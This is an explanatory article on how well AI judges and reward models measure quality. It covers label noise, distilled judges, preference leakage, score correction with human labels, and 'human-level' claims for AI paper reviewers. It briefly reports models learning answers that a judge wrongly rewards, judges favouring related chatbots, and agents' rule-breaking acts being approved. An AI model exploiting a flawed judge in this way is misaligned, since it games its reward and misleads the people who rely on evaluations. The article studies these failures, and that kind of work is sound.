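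High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee that a judge will be good for training other models either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing and used them to train other models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

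In one case, a writing model trained with a reasoning judge that had 83.2% accuracy on a fixed test reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501. By then, another writing model, trained with an untrained version of the judge that had 60.0% accuracy, was rated 542. As a model learns, it produces answers unlike those in the fixed test and may find ones that the judge wrongly rewards.

However, the ratings came from a larger language model that also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share blind spots with judges of that type. A smaller follow-up with another model as the evaluator was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge by different methods, so any difference between them may not be due to the reasoning.

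Noise in the training labels is separate from noise in the test. If a share p of people prefer an answer, flipping each label with probability η < ½ changes the share of labels favoring that answer to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above one half whenever p is. With enough data, a reward model should therefore learn the same preferences with less confidence.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by flipping 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the theory predicts. Because guessing already scores 50%, Shen and colleagues are too generous in describing all four datasets as extremely robust to noise. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would score 66.5% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, which preserves most of its skill, but about 55% if it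 kept 79%, which is not much better than guessing.

Random flips also make each label less informative. If 30% of labels are flipped, a reward model needs at least six times as many labels to learn a preference equally well (1/0.4² = 6.25, by the same squared rule as in testing).

Extra labels may matter less than this suggests, because their benefit diminishes quickly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the gain from a reward model grows with M, the number of comparisons used to train it. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained small ones on up to 300,000 of its preferences. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and the large model scored the choice. The best gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant.

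This pattern persisted when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 95% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99% without noise. But Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and slope of each curve separately, so the fit shows that the gain grew in the same way, but not how much smaller it was. Their noise also had fairly mild effects because it fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice matters little. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, flipped labels on clear and close pairs alike.

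The formula may explain why noisy labels can still be good enough for training. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 50,000 labels instead of 300,000 would lose only about 7% of it. Random noise that makes five in six labels useless would then reduce the gain only slightly, even though it greatly lowers the ceiling on a benchmark with equally noisy labels.

Neither experiment tested errors that voters share. If voters prefer longer answers regardless of quality, additional labels reinforce the reward model's bias toward longer answers, and the chatbot trained with that model will write them.

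## Judges trained on another model's verdicts

Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers instead train judges on the verdicts of a stronger language model. These are called distilled judges, and the stronger model is called the teacher. One team paid about $4,000 for GPT-4's verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers, or about four cents per pair. A distilled judge also runs on the developer's own machines and stays the same, while a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. But a distilled judge can learn the teacher's biases along with its skill, and a test that the teacher labelled cannot reveal those biases.

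### How developers make a distilled judge

Prometheus 2 is an open judge that scores an answer from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two, using criteria that the user supplies. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, describe how they trained it. They reused data from an earlier judge, which Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, had built almost entirely with GPT-4:

1. The researchers wrote 50 scoring guides, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000. Each guide describes one criterion, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss, and what earns each score.
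2. GPT-4 wrote 20 prompts for each guide.
3. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one to deserve each score, and explained the scores. This produced 100,000 scored answers.
4. The researchers paired up the answers to each prompt and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. GPT-4 wrote a comparison for each pair.
5. They trained one copy of an open model on the scores and another on the pairs, then merged the two copies' parameters into a single model.

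The larger merged judge matched people's choices 79% of the time on average across three tests, compared with 75% for a model trained on both kinds of data at once.

Each label in this data is the score that GPT-4 wrote the answer to match, rather than a score it gave the finished answer. When GPT-4 later scored answers made in the same way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only 0.74.

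Other teams had the teacher judge answers from existing models. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 compare answers from five small models and discarded every verdict that changed with the order of the answers. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) had GPT-4 score two answers to each of 100,000 questions. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score 255,864 answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, then trained a reward model on the average of the four scores.

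Developers still use the approach. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) mentions M-Prometheus, a newer multilingual judge, although the team used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade its English and Hindi model. The small reward models that Aouad and colleagues trained in 2026 were also distilled judges, and the experiment measured how well they served their teacher model's preferences, not people's.

### Agreement with the teacher and with people

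The table gives agreement rates where judges chose between answers, and correlations where they scored them. FLASK is a benchmark of 2,000 answers that both people and language models have scored.

| Distilled judge | Teacher | Student with teacher's labels | Student with people | Teacher with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, 7 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 | No figure | 59% | 63% |
| PandaLM, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | No figure | 67% | 63% |
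| JudgeLM, 33 billion | GPT-4 | 89% | 75% | 66% |
| Prometheus 2 (larger version), pairs | GPT-4 | 91% | 72% to 86% | 80% to 91% |
| Prometheus 2 (larger version), FLASK scores | GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | No figure | 65% to 68% | 60% with one person, 69% with a majority of three |

Students agree with their teachers more than with people in every row with both figures. For the two sets of pairs, some of the gap may arise because the teacher's labels and the human labels cover different answers. The FLASK scores avoid this problem.

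Zhu and colleagues point out that JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, which exceeded 90% in one version, is higher than the 82% agreement between people in MT-Bench. But JudgeLM's figure measures how well it predicts GPT-4, while agreement between people is relevant to how well a judge can predict people. On a human-labelled test, JudgeLM scored 75%.

Prometheus 2 shows that testing a judge on its teacher's labels can be misleading. On pairs labeled by GPT-4, its teacher, the two versions of Prometheus 2 scored 91% and 93%, while GPT-4 itself scored 86%. On all three tests with human labels, GPT-4 did better than either version. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that Prometheus 2 was the better judge.

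A judge's correlation with people also depends on which answers it scores. The first Prometheus correlated with people at 0.897 on 45 answers, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882, but at only 0.45 on FLASK. Some of the 45 came from the set that GPT-4 had written to deserve scores from 1 to 5, so they probably varied far more in quality than ordinary answers do, which would raise the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. With so few answers, the difference between 0.897 and 0.882 could also easily be due to chance.

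JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts and beat GPT-4 by nine points on a human-labelled test, but it may have won partly by calling fewer ties. The test came from Wang and colleagues, who ran GPT-4 on both orders of the answers and recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed. GPT-4 ended up with 330 ties on 999 pairs, while people had called only 105. At least 225 of GPT-4's ties were therefore wrong, and these make up about two thirds of all its errors.

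### Why a student can beat its teacher

A simple model shows how a student could do better than its teacher at predicting people without seeing a single human label:

teacher's score = shared quality + consistent bias + random error

Shared quality is again what human raters agree on. The consistent bias is whatever the teacher regularly rewards but people do not, such as extra length. The random error follows no pattern from one answer to the next.

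A student trained on many verdicts learns to predict the teacher's expected score. Random errors mostly cancel, because an error on one answer gives no information about the next. The bias does follow a pattern, so the student learns it as readily as it learns quality. In the ideal case,

student's score = shared quality + consistent bias

Suppose the variances of shared quality, bias and random error are 1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the three are uncorrelated. Then

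teacher with shared quality: 1/√(1 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.75

student with shared quality: 1/√(1 + 0.3) = 0.88

student with teacher: √(1.3/1.8) = 0.85

A real human rater adds noise, which multiplies the first two correlations by √r1, where r1 is the reliability of a single rater. The table uses r1 = 0.41 and applies the normal model to convert each correlation into agreement on random pairs.

| | Correlation | Agreement on a random pair |
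|---|---|---|
| Student with teacher | 0.85 | 82% |
| Perfect judge with one person | 0.64 | 72% |
| Student with one person | 0.56 | 69% |
| Teacher with one person | 0.48 | 66% |
| Two people | 0.41 | 63% |

The student predicts people's judgments better than its teacher does because it leaves out the teacher's random error, but its correlation of 0.85 with the teacher is no evidence of this. If the variances were swapped, to 0.3 for shared quality and 1 for bias, the student would still correlate with its teacher at 0.85, but its correlation with shared quality would drop from 0.88 to 0.48.

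The student scores 82% on a test that the teacher labelled, ten points above the human ceiling of 72%. That ceiling doesn't apply here because the test contains no human labels. A judge that measured shared quality perfectly would score only 77% on the same test, so it would rank below the biased student.

### How well the assumptions hold

With these variances, two runs of the teacher on the same answers would correlate at 0.72. GPT-4 seems to have been more consistent. Kim and colleagues compared three runs with three others and found correlations from 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark. If they averaged each set of three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation between single runs of 0.63 to 0.87. If they did not, a student has much less to gain. At a correlation of 0.90, the random error variance is only 0.14, and the teacher correlates with shared quality at 0.83, close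 to the ideal student's 0.88.

Running the teacher repeatedly on the same answers can underestimate how much of its error the student doesn't pick up, because the teacher may make the same odd mistake about one answer every time. If such mistakes follow no pattern across answers, the student cannot learn them, and they are random error in its training data.

Real students also make mistakes of their own. A student beats its teacher only if these mistakes have less variance than the random error it avoids copying from its teacher. Larger students should be more likely to meet this condition, and the results mostly fit. PandaLM did worse than its teacher with 7 billion parameters and better with 70 billion. On the same test, JudgeLM's score rose from 65% with 7 billion parameters to 75% with 33 billion.

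Prometheus 2 correlated less strongly with human scores on FLASK than GPT-4 did, but training may still have filtered out some of GPT-4's random error. If Prometheus 2 were only a noisy copy of GPT-4, its correlation with people would be the product of its correlation with GPT-4 and GPT-4's correlation with people, 0.659 × 0.679 = 0.45. The actual figure was 0.555, so its scores share something with people's scores that GPT-4's individual scores lack. Losing random error would have this effect, but so would knowledge the model had before it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, since the open model it was built on already correlated with people at 0.42.

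Whether Prometheus 2 inherited a bias is harder to tell. If it had only shared quality in common with GPT-4, their correlation would be

0.555 × 0.679 / reliability of the human scores

This equals the observed 0.659 if the reliability of the human scores is 0.57. If the reliability is higher, the two models must share something that people do not; otherwise, they need not. So until someone measures how noisy the human scores are, it is only weak evidence of bias that a judge agrees more with its teacher than with people.

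Developers can reduce a bias they know about. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on pairs of answers shown in both orders, with the same winner each time. It then gave the same verdict after a swap 91% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4. This works because nobody thinks order should matter. Length bias is harder to reduce because a longer answer is sometimes better.

Checking one AI judge against another does not remove the need for human labels. Two judges with the variances above would correlate at 0.72 if they had the same bias but only 0.56 if their biases were unrelated, so a shared bias makes them look more reliable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed 89.4% of the time on whether answers were accurate, and cites this as confirmation that the evaluation is reliable. However, two of the three are from the Llama 4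 family and may share biases. The judges' instructions are better evidence of reliability, because the researchers adapted them from earlier work that had found strong agreement with people.

### Judges that favour related chatbots

A judge's bias is most harmful when only some of the chatbots it compares share it. Developers often train chatbots on answers from a leading model and then use that model, or a close relative, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this practice inflates a chatbot's results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another on new questions.

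The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its related judge exceeds its average win rate from both judges. If each judge gives its related copy 60% of the wins and the other copy 40%, each copy averages 50%, so the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, equivalent to each judge giving its own copy about 62% of the wins. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on how much two judges' tastes differ, so any bias they share cancels out, and GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their score near zero.

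Using GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that supplied the training answers.

| Model that supplied the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A small model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

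The second row shows that a judge's preferences remain almost as strong after two rounds of training. A distilled judge should likewise favour chatbots trained on its teacher's answers, although this experiment did not test that.

Much of the leakage comes from style. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from their own copies, but a small classifier trained for the task told the three copies apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

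Training a chatbot on a judge's verdicts produced a leakage score of 5.2%, much lower than the score from training it on the judge's answers. The chatbots trained on verdicts had first learned from human-written answers, so they had less chance to copy the judge's style.

These scores show that judges differ, but not which judge is right, so Li and colleagues also used pairs with human labels, in which one answer came from a chatbot related to GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related chatbot's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other answer. An adjustment fitted to separate data reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Asking GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help.

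Noise in the human labels can produce such a difference on its own. Suppose the related chatbot gives the better answer in 60% of pairs and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. A perfect judge would then disagree with 27% of the labels that favour the other chatbot and 14% of those that favour the related one, so it would appear biased towards the related chatbot by 13 points. If the related chatbot were usually worse, the noise would hide part of any real bias towards it.

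### Correcting a judge's score with human labels

Developers can measure a judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled and then correct its overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that medical researchers published in 1978 for screening tests. The method requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

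Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a chatbot that is right half the time. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so it reports a score of 60%. The correction recovers the true figure:

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

Without the correction, the judge makes chatbots look more alike than they are. It would score a chatbot that is right 90% of the time at 84%, and a true gap of 40 points would appear as 24.

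The correction adds uncertainty because both rates are estimated from a limited number of answers labeled by people. With labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected score of 50% is uncertain by about nine points either way, even if the judge has scored millions of answers. If people labeled 200 random answers from the chatbot without a judge, the uncertainty would be about seven points. For a chatbot that is right half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity gives less uncertainty than labeling the same number of answers directly only if both rates are above roughly 85%.

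Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. The shortfall on Chatbot Arena may be due as much to the votes as to the judges. If two chatbots are evenly matched and voters depart from the majority 20% of the time, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will have a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%, short of the 85% it needs.

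The method treats the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and leave disagreement between people to future work, but it has serious consequences. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the judge is perfect, and human raters mislabel a random 10% of answers. The raters accept 74% of the answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Measured against their labels, the perfect judge has a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 69.2%, and the correction gives

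(0.80 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.973 + 0.692 − 1) = 0.74

The judge's score was right, and the correction replaced it with the raters' score, including their errors. Errors that raters share have the same effect. If they accept a fifth of all wrong answers because those answers sound confident, a chatbot that is right half the time gets a corrected score of 60%. More labels of the same kind would make the developer more certain of that score without bringing it closer to 50%.

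Noisy labels also undermine one of the method's main advantages. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's two rates do not, so a developer could measure the rates once and reuse them. But rates measured against noisy labels do change. Suppose the same perfect judge scores a second chatbot, which is right 50% of the time. It reports 50%, and the raters would also accept 50%. Correcting with the rates from the first chatbot gives

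(0.50 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.973 + 0.692 − 1) = 0.29

The judge's measured specificity was low because most of the first chatbot's answers were correct, so many of the answers that raters rejected were actually correct. The second chatbot gives fewer correct answers for raters to reject by mistake, and the judge's specificity would be 90% when measured against the labels for those answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small number of human labels to rule out implausible error rates. A version that also separates answers by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest rival method. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot remove errors that the raters share.

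Preference leakage is another reason to measure the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones in general, but rejects only 50% of wrong answers from a chatbot trained on the judge's own answers. If that chatbot is right half the time, the judge will score it at 70%, and correcting with the general error rates only lowers the score to 67%. A distilled judge's error rates also need to be measured against human verdicts, because rates measured against its teacher's verdicts would correct its scores towards the teacher's opinion.

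## AI reviewers that match one human reviewer

Developers often call an AI judge human-level once it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They have made this claim for two AI reviewers of machine-learning papers. The published figures largely support the claim in both cases, but a perfect judge would agree with people considerably more.

### The Stanford reviewer

In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng describe a free online tool from Stanford University that searches for work related to a paper, summarises that work and writes a review of the paper. The tool also rates seven aspects of the paper, such as its originality and the soundness of its experiments, and combines the ratings into a score using a linear regression. Jiang and Ng fitted the regression to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested it on 147 others.

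Jiang and Ng report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw scores. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.41, and scores from the AI and one human reviewer had a correlation of 0.42. They conclude that the AI "is approaching human-level performance".

The correlation between two reviewers estimates r1, so a perfect judge of shared quality would correlate with one reviewer at √0.41 = 0.64. The table uses the normal model to convert each correlation into agreement on pairs of papers.

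| Compared with one human reviewer | Correlation | Agreement on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| A second human reviewer | 0.41 | 63% |
| The Stanford reviewer | 0.42 | 64% |
| A perfect judge | 0.64 | 72% |

The AI's score is therefore about as informative as one more reviewer's score, and well below the ceiling. With 147 papers, its correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.54, so the AI could be clearly worse or clearly better than a second reviewer.

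The ceiling of 0.64 also depends on reviewers having made their errors independently, which they probably did not. ICLR's website shows post-discussion ratings for 2025, and Jiang and Ng probably used those. The first-round ratings that Arbuzov and colleagues analysed for the same year correlated at only 0.19. If a quarter of the 0.41 correlation between reviewers comes from errors they picked up from one another, the ceiling falls to √0.31, or about 0.55. A new reviewer who had missed the discussion would then correlate with one of the original reviewers at only 0.31. The AI missed the discussion too, so 0.31 would be the fairer figure to compare with its 0.42, and on that assumption the tool is better than one reviewer.

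Jiang and Ng also measured how well each score predicts acceptance, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random accepted paper has a higher score than a random rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.84 for one human score and 0.75 for the AI's. Jiang and Ng warn against comparing the two directly, because the conference based its decisions partly on that human score.

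That advantage can explain nearly all of the gap. Suppose four people review each paper and the conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest averages. One reviewer's score makes up a quarter of the average, so it correlates with the average at 0.75. The AI correlates with each reviewer at 0.42 and with their average at 0.56. In the normal model, these correlations give AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.77, close to the real figures. The human score's lead is therefore not evidence that a human reviewer judges papers better than the AI does.

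### The Automated Reviewer and its human baseline

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with machine learning research projects, runs the experiments and writes the papers. They also built an Automated Reviewer to grade those papers. The reviewer uses a language model to write five reviews, then has it act as area chair, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

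Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. One test used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the language model's training data, and another used papers from 2025, which could not have been. Sakana AI, which led the project, announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance".

Lu and colleagues' human baseline comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Its figures match the published counts if the first committee's decisions are treated as correct and the 118 withdrawn papers are excluded. The acceptance shares and the last two rows below are calculated from the published figures.

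| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017 to 2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test papers that the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Plain accuracy of rejecting every paper | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
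| F1 score of accepting every paper | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2

Balanced accuracy is a reasonable way to compare tests with different acceptance rates, because guessing scores 0.5 whatever the rate. On this measure the Automated Reviewer did about as well as a second NeurIPS committee, which is a higher standard than a single reviewer because each committee had about three reviewers and an area chair. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.56, as in the normal model of NeurIPS 2021, a perfect judge with the committees' acceptance rate would have a balanced accuracy of about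 0.76. The ceiling at ICLR may differ, because its reviews may be more or less noisy.

The F1 score counts only acceptances:

F1 = 2 × papers that both accept / (papers the judge accepts + papers the conference accepts)

Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends heavily on acceptance rates. If the conference accepts a share a of the papers and the judge accepts a share b at random, the expected F1 score is 2ab/(a + b). Random decisions scored 0.47 and 0.48 in Lu and colleagues' two tests. Two NeurIPS committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would score only 0.23, or 0.26 without the withdrawn papers. So the human score of 0.49 is further above chance than the Automated Reviewer's 0.62 and 0.67. A judge that accepted every 2025 paper without reading it would score 0.61, which is also higher than the human score.

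The error rates explain the rest of the difference. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected, and rejected 52% of those it accepted. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer's rates were reversed, at 52% and 17%. It was equally accurate overall but far more lenient, accepting about 66% of the papers while the conference accepted 44%. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so leniency lowers the score little. A human committee that accepted more papers until its error rates matched the Automated Reviewer's would also have an F1 score of 0.67 on these papers.

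Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer's lead in F1 is statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, the two scores come from different mixes of papers, and a significance test does not make them comparable.

With ICLR's acceptance rate of 32% and the error rates from 2025, the Automated Reviewer would accept 62% of submissions, more than half of which the conference would have rejected. Requiring a higher score for acceptance would reduce these false acceptances, but it would also reject more of the papers that the conference accepts.

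The drop in balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66 is within the margin of error, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge it may mean that the language model had memorized some of the older papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that recent models can identify who wrote an already decided paper from its title alone, so papers newer than the model's training data make a safer test.

### Why agreement above the human rate is a low bar

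Some AI judges agree with people more than people agree with each other. This can sound like a sign that they have surpassed human judgment, but the model of scores used so far predicts it for any judge that is less noisy than one rater. Let g be the correlation between a judge's score and shared quality. Then

judge with one rater: g × √r1

one rater with another: √r1 × √r1 = r1

The judge passes this test whenever g is greater than √r1, a single rater's own correlation with shared quality. If r1 is 0.3, a judge can pass even if two thirds of the variance in its scores is unrelated to shared quality.

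In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models and three human annotators scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Four models had a kappa between 0.804 and 0.813 with the annotators. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and think the pattern could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task.

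Such a small lead needs neither explanation. If kappa behaves like a correlation here, a perfect judge would reach about 0.89, and even the best of the four is far below that. Han and colleagues' test for "human-like" judgment also requires a model's kappa to be within one standard deviation of the human average. The published scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a perfect judge would fail the test by scoring about four standard deviations above the human average.

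An AI judge can also beat individual people by enough to suggest that it is more accurate. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated days of office work. A language model checks each agent's work against a list of specific requirements, such as not offering a customer something before a manager approves. Human reviewers who had not seen the model's verdicts agreed with it on 93.1% of checks and with a second reviewer on 90.4%.

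The formulas for two votes per item give an estimate of the judge's true accuracy. If every reviewer is equally likely to err on every check, then

η = (1 − √(2 × 0.904 − 1)) / 2 = 0.05

a = (0.931 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.98

So each reviewer would be wrong on about 5% of checks and the judge on about 2%. In the study by Barres and colleagues, pairs of reviewers also discussed their verdicts until they agreed, which gave a better standard for testing the judge. The judge matched this consensus on 97.8% of checks, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But whenever it differed from the consensus on whether an agent had passed a whole day's work, it was too lenient, so its few errors were not random.

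Much of this accuracy comes from giving the judge the list of requirements. Barres and colleagues also asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well without showing them the list. Four of the five answered no for only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed a check. They often described the act that broke a requirement and approved of it. Without the list, a judge has to decide what counts as good work, as a peer reviewer does.

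### Comparing the judge and the human with the same thing

Researchers sometimes make a judge look better than people by comparing the judge with a panel's average but comparing people in pairs. Suppose six people rate each item and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 (r1 = 0.5). A judge exactly as good as one person would correlate with the average of all six at 0.65. Comparing each person with the average of the other five makes the comparison fair, and also gives a correlation of 0.65.

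He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this remedy to three collections of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of short programs. In all three, the original researchers' best reported judge agreed with the panel less than a held-out person did. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

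An AI judge can seem better than people on disputed items even after this correction. He and colleagues showed why by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, picked the items on which the remaining raters disagreed, and compared everyone on those items. The held-out person also appeared to beat the others. Picking items this way guarantees that the raters used to pick them will look inconsistent, but it doesn't have that effect on anyone else, human or machine. For code summaries, this effect reproduced GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage in judging whether a summary covered the important content.

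*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger mismatch between judge and baseline. Language models proposed hypotheses based on the research questions of recent preprints, and the preprints' authors rated them. After screening, the study had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. For biology and social science, the model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and on whether the ratings were for novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true.

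Bao and colleagues conclude that the reward model exceeds agreement between reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. But that figure comes from conference reviewers' ratings of 26,731 submitted papers, not from ratings of the hypotheses. An author considering ideas for her own next project has different knowledge and aims from a reviewer judging a stranger's finished paper. Hypotheses about one research question may also be harder to tell apart than two random papers. So 61.0% could be too high or too low an estimate of how well people agree about these hypotheses, which is unknown. A co-author's ratings of the same hypotheses would give a better baseline.

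Even for papers, the ceiling is higher than 61.0%. That figure corresponds to an r1 of 0.34, the same as the average for journal manuscripts. At that r1, a perfect judge would agree with one reviewer on about 70% of pairs.

Bao and colleagues are more critical of language models that only follow a prompt. These models' ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most, though two conference reviewers agree no better than that if their r1 is 0.34. The same kind of judge did badly on pairs of hypotheses, with OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research picking the right one 41% to 55% of the time. This is probably partly because the correlation also reflects differences between papers, whereas each pair concerns a single paper. The models also gave many hypotheses nearly the same rating, which makes it hard to choose between them. When Bao and colleagues had models compare two hypotheses directly,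 the models chose correctly 53% to 61% of the time.

The language models rated nearly everything as fairly good, and they favoured AI-generated hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 gave these an average novelty score of 7.30 out of 9, compared with 6.20 for the scientists' own hypotheses. A similar preference could affect the Automated Reviewer, which Lu and colleagues used to show that The AI Scientist's papers get better with newer language models. Some of that improvement might come from the papers becoming more like what the reviewing model scores highly.

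### How many human reviewers an AI is worth

A more informative measure than "human-level" is the number of human reviewers whose average score would be as accurate as the AI's. An average of k reviewers correlates with shared quality at √rk, so the AI is worth k reviewers if g² equals rk. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for k gives

k = g²(1 − r1) / (r1(1 − g²))

For the Stanford reviewer, g² is 0.42²/0.41 = 0.43, which makes it worth 1.1 human reviewers. Accounting only for uncertainty in the 0.42 correlation, the range is about a third of a reviewer to three and a half reviewers. Small differences in correlation change this estimate a lot, so a test needs many more than 147 papers to measure the reviewer equivalent well.

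*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. Eight language models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 did best. But the eight together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from model to model, and Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Suppose that each model is as accurate as one human, that human errors are independent, and that the errors of any two models correlate at c. Then m models are worth

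m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

human reviewers. Values of c between about 0.24 and 0.33 reproduce Wei and colleagues' result for eight models, and the formula then gives the value of smaller and larger panels.

| Number of models | Worth in human reviewers if c = 0.33 | Worth in human reviewers if c = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 4.2 |

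On these assumptions, doubling a panel from four models to eight adds the equivalent of roughly half a human reviewer, and no number of such models could match five human reviewers. With an r1 of 0.3, eight models would agree with one human reviewer on about 63% of random pairs of papers, compared with 60% for a second human reviewer and 68% for a perfect judge, which is the ceiling.

Language models also make correlated errors outside peer review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, in one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies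 and had different designs. Choosing models from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. Diversifying the models was also one of six remedies that Wei and colleagues tried without success.

Models' ratings also moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews, but they agreed no better with human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), a news report on Wei and colleagues' study. In the replay of ICLR's discussions, scores that simply moved towards one another had a similar effect. A developer who wants several AI opinions should collect them before any model sees another's review.

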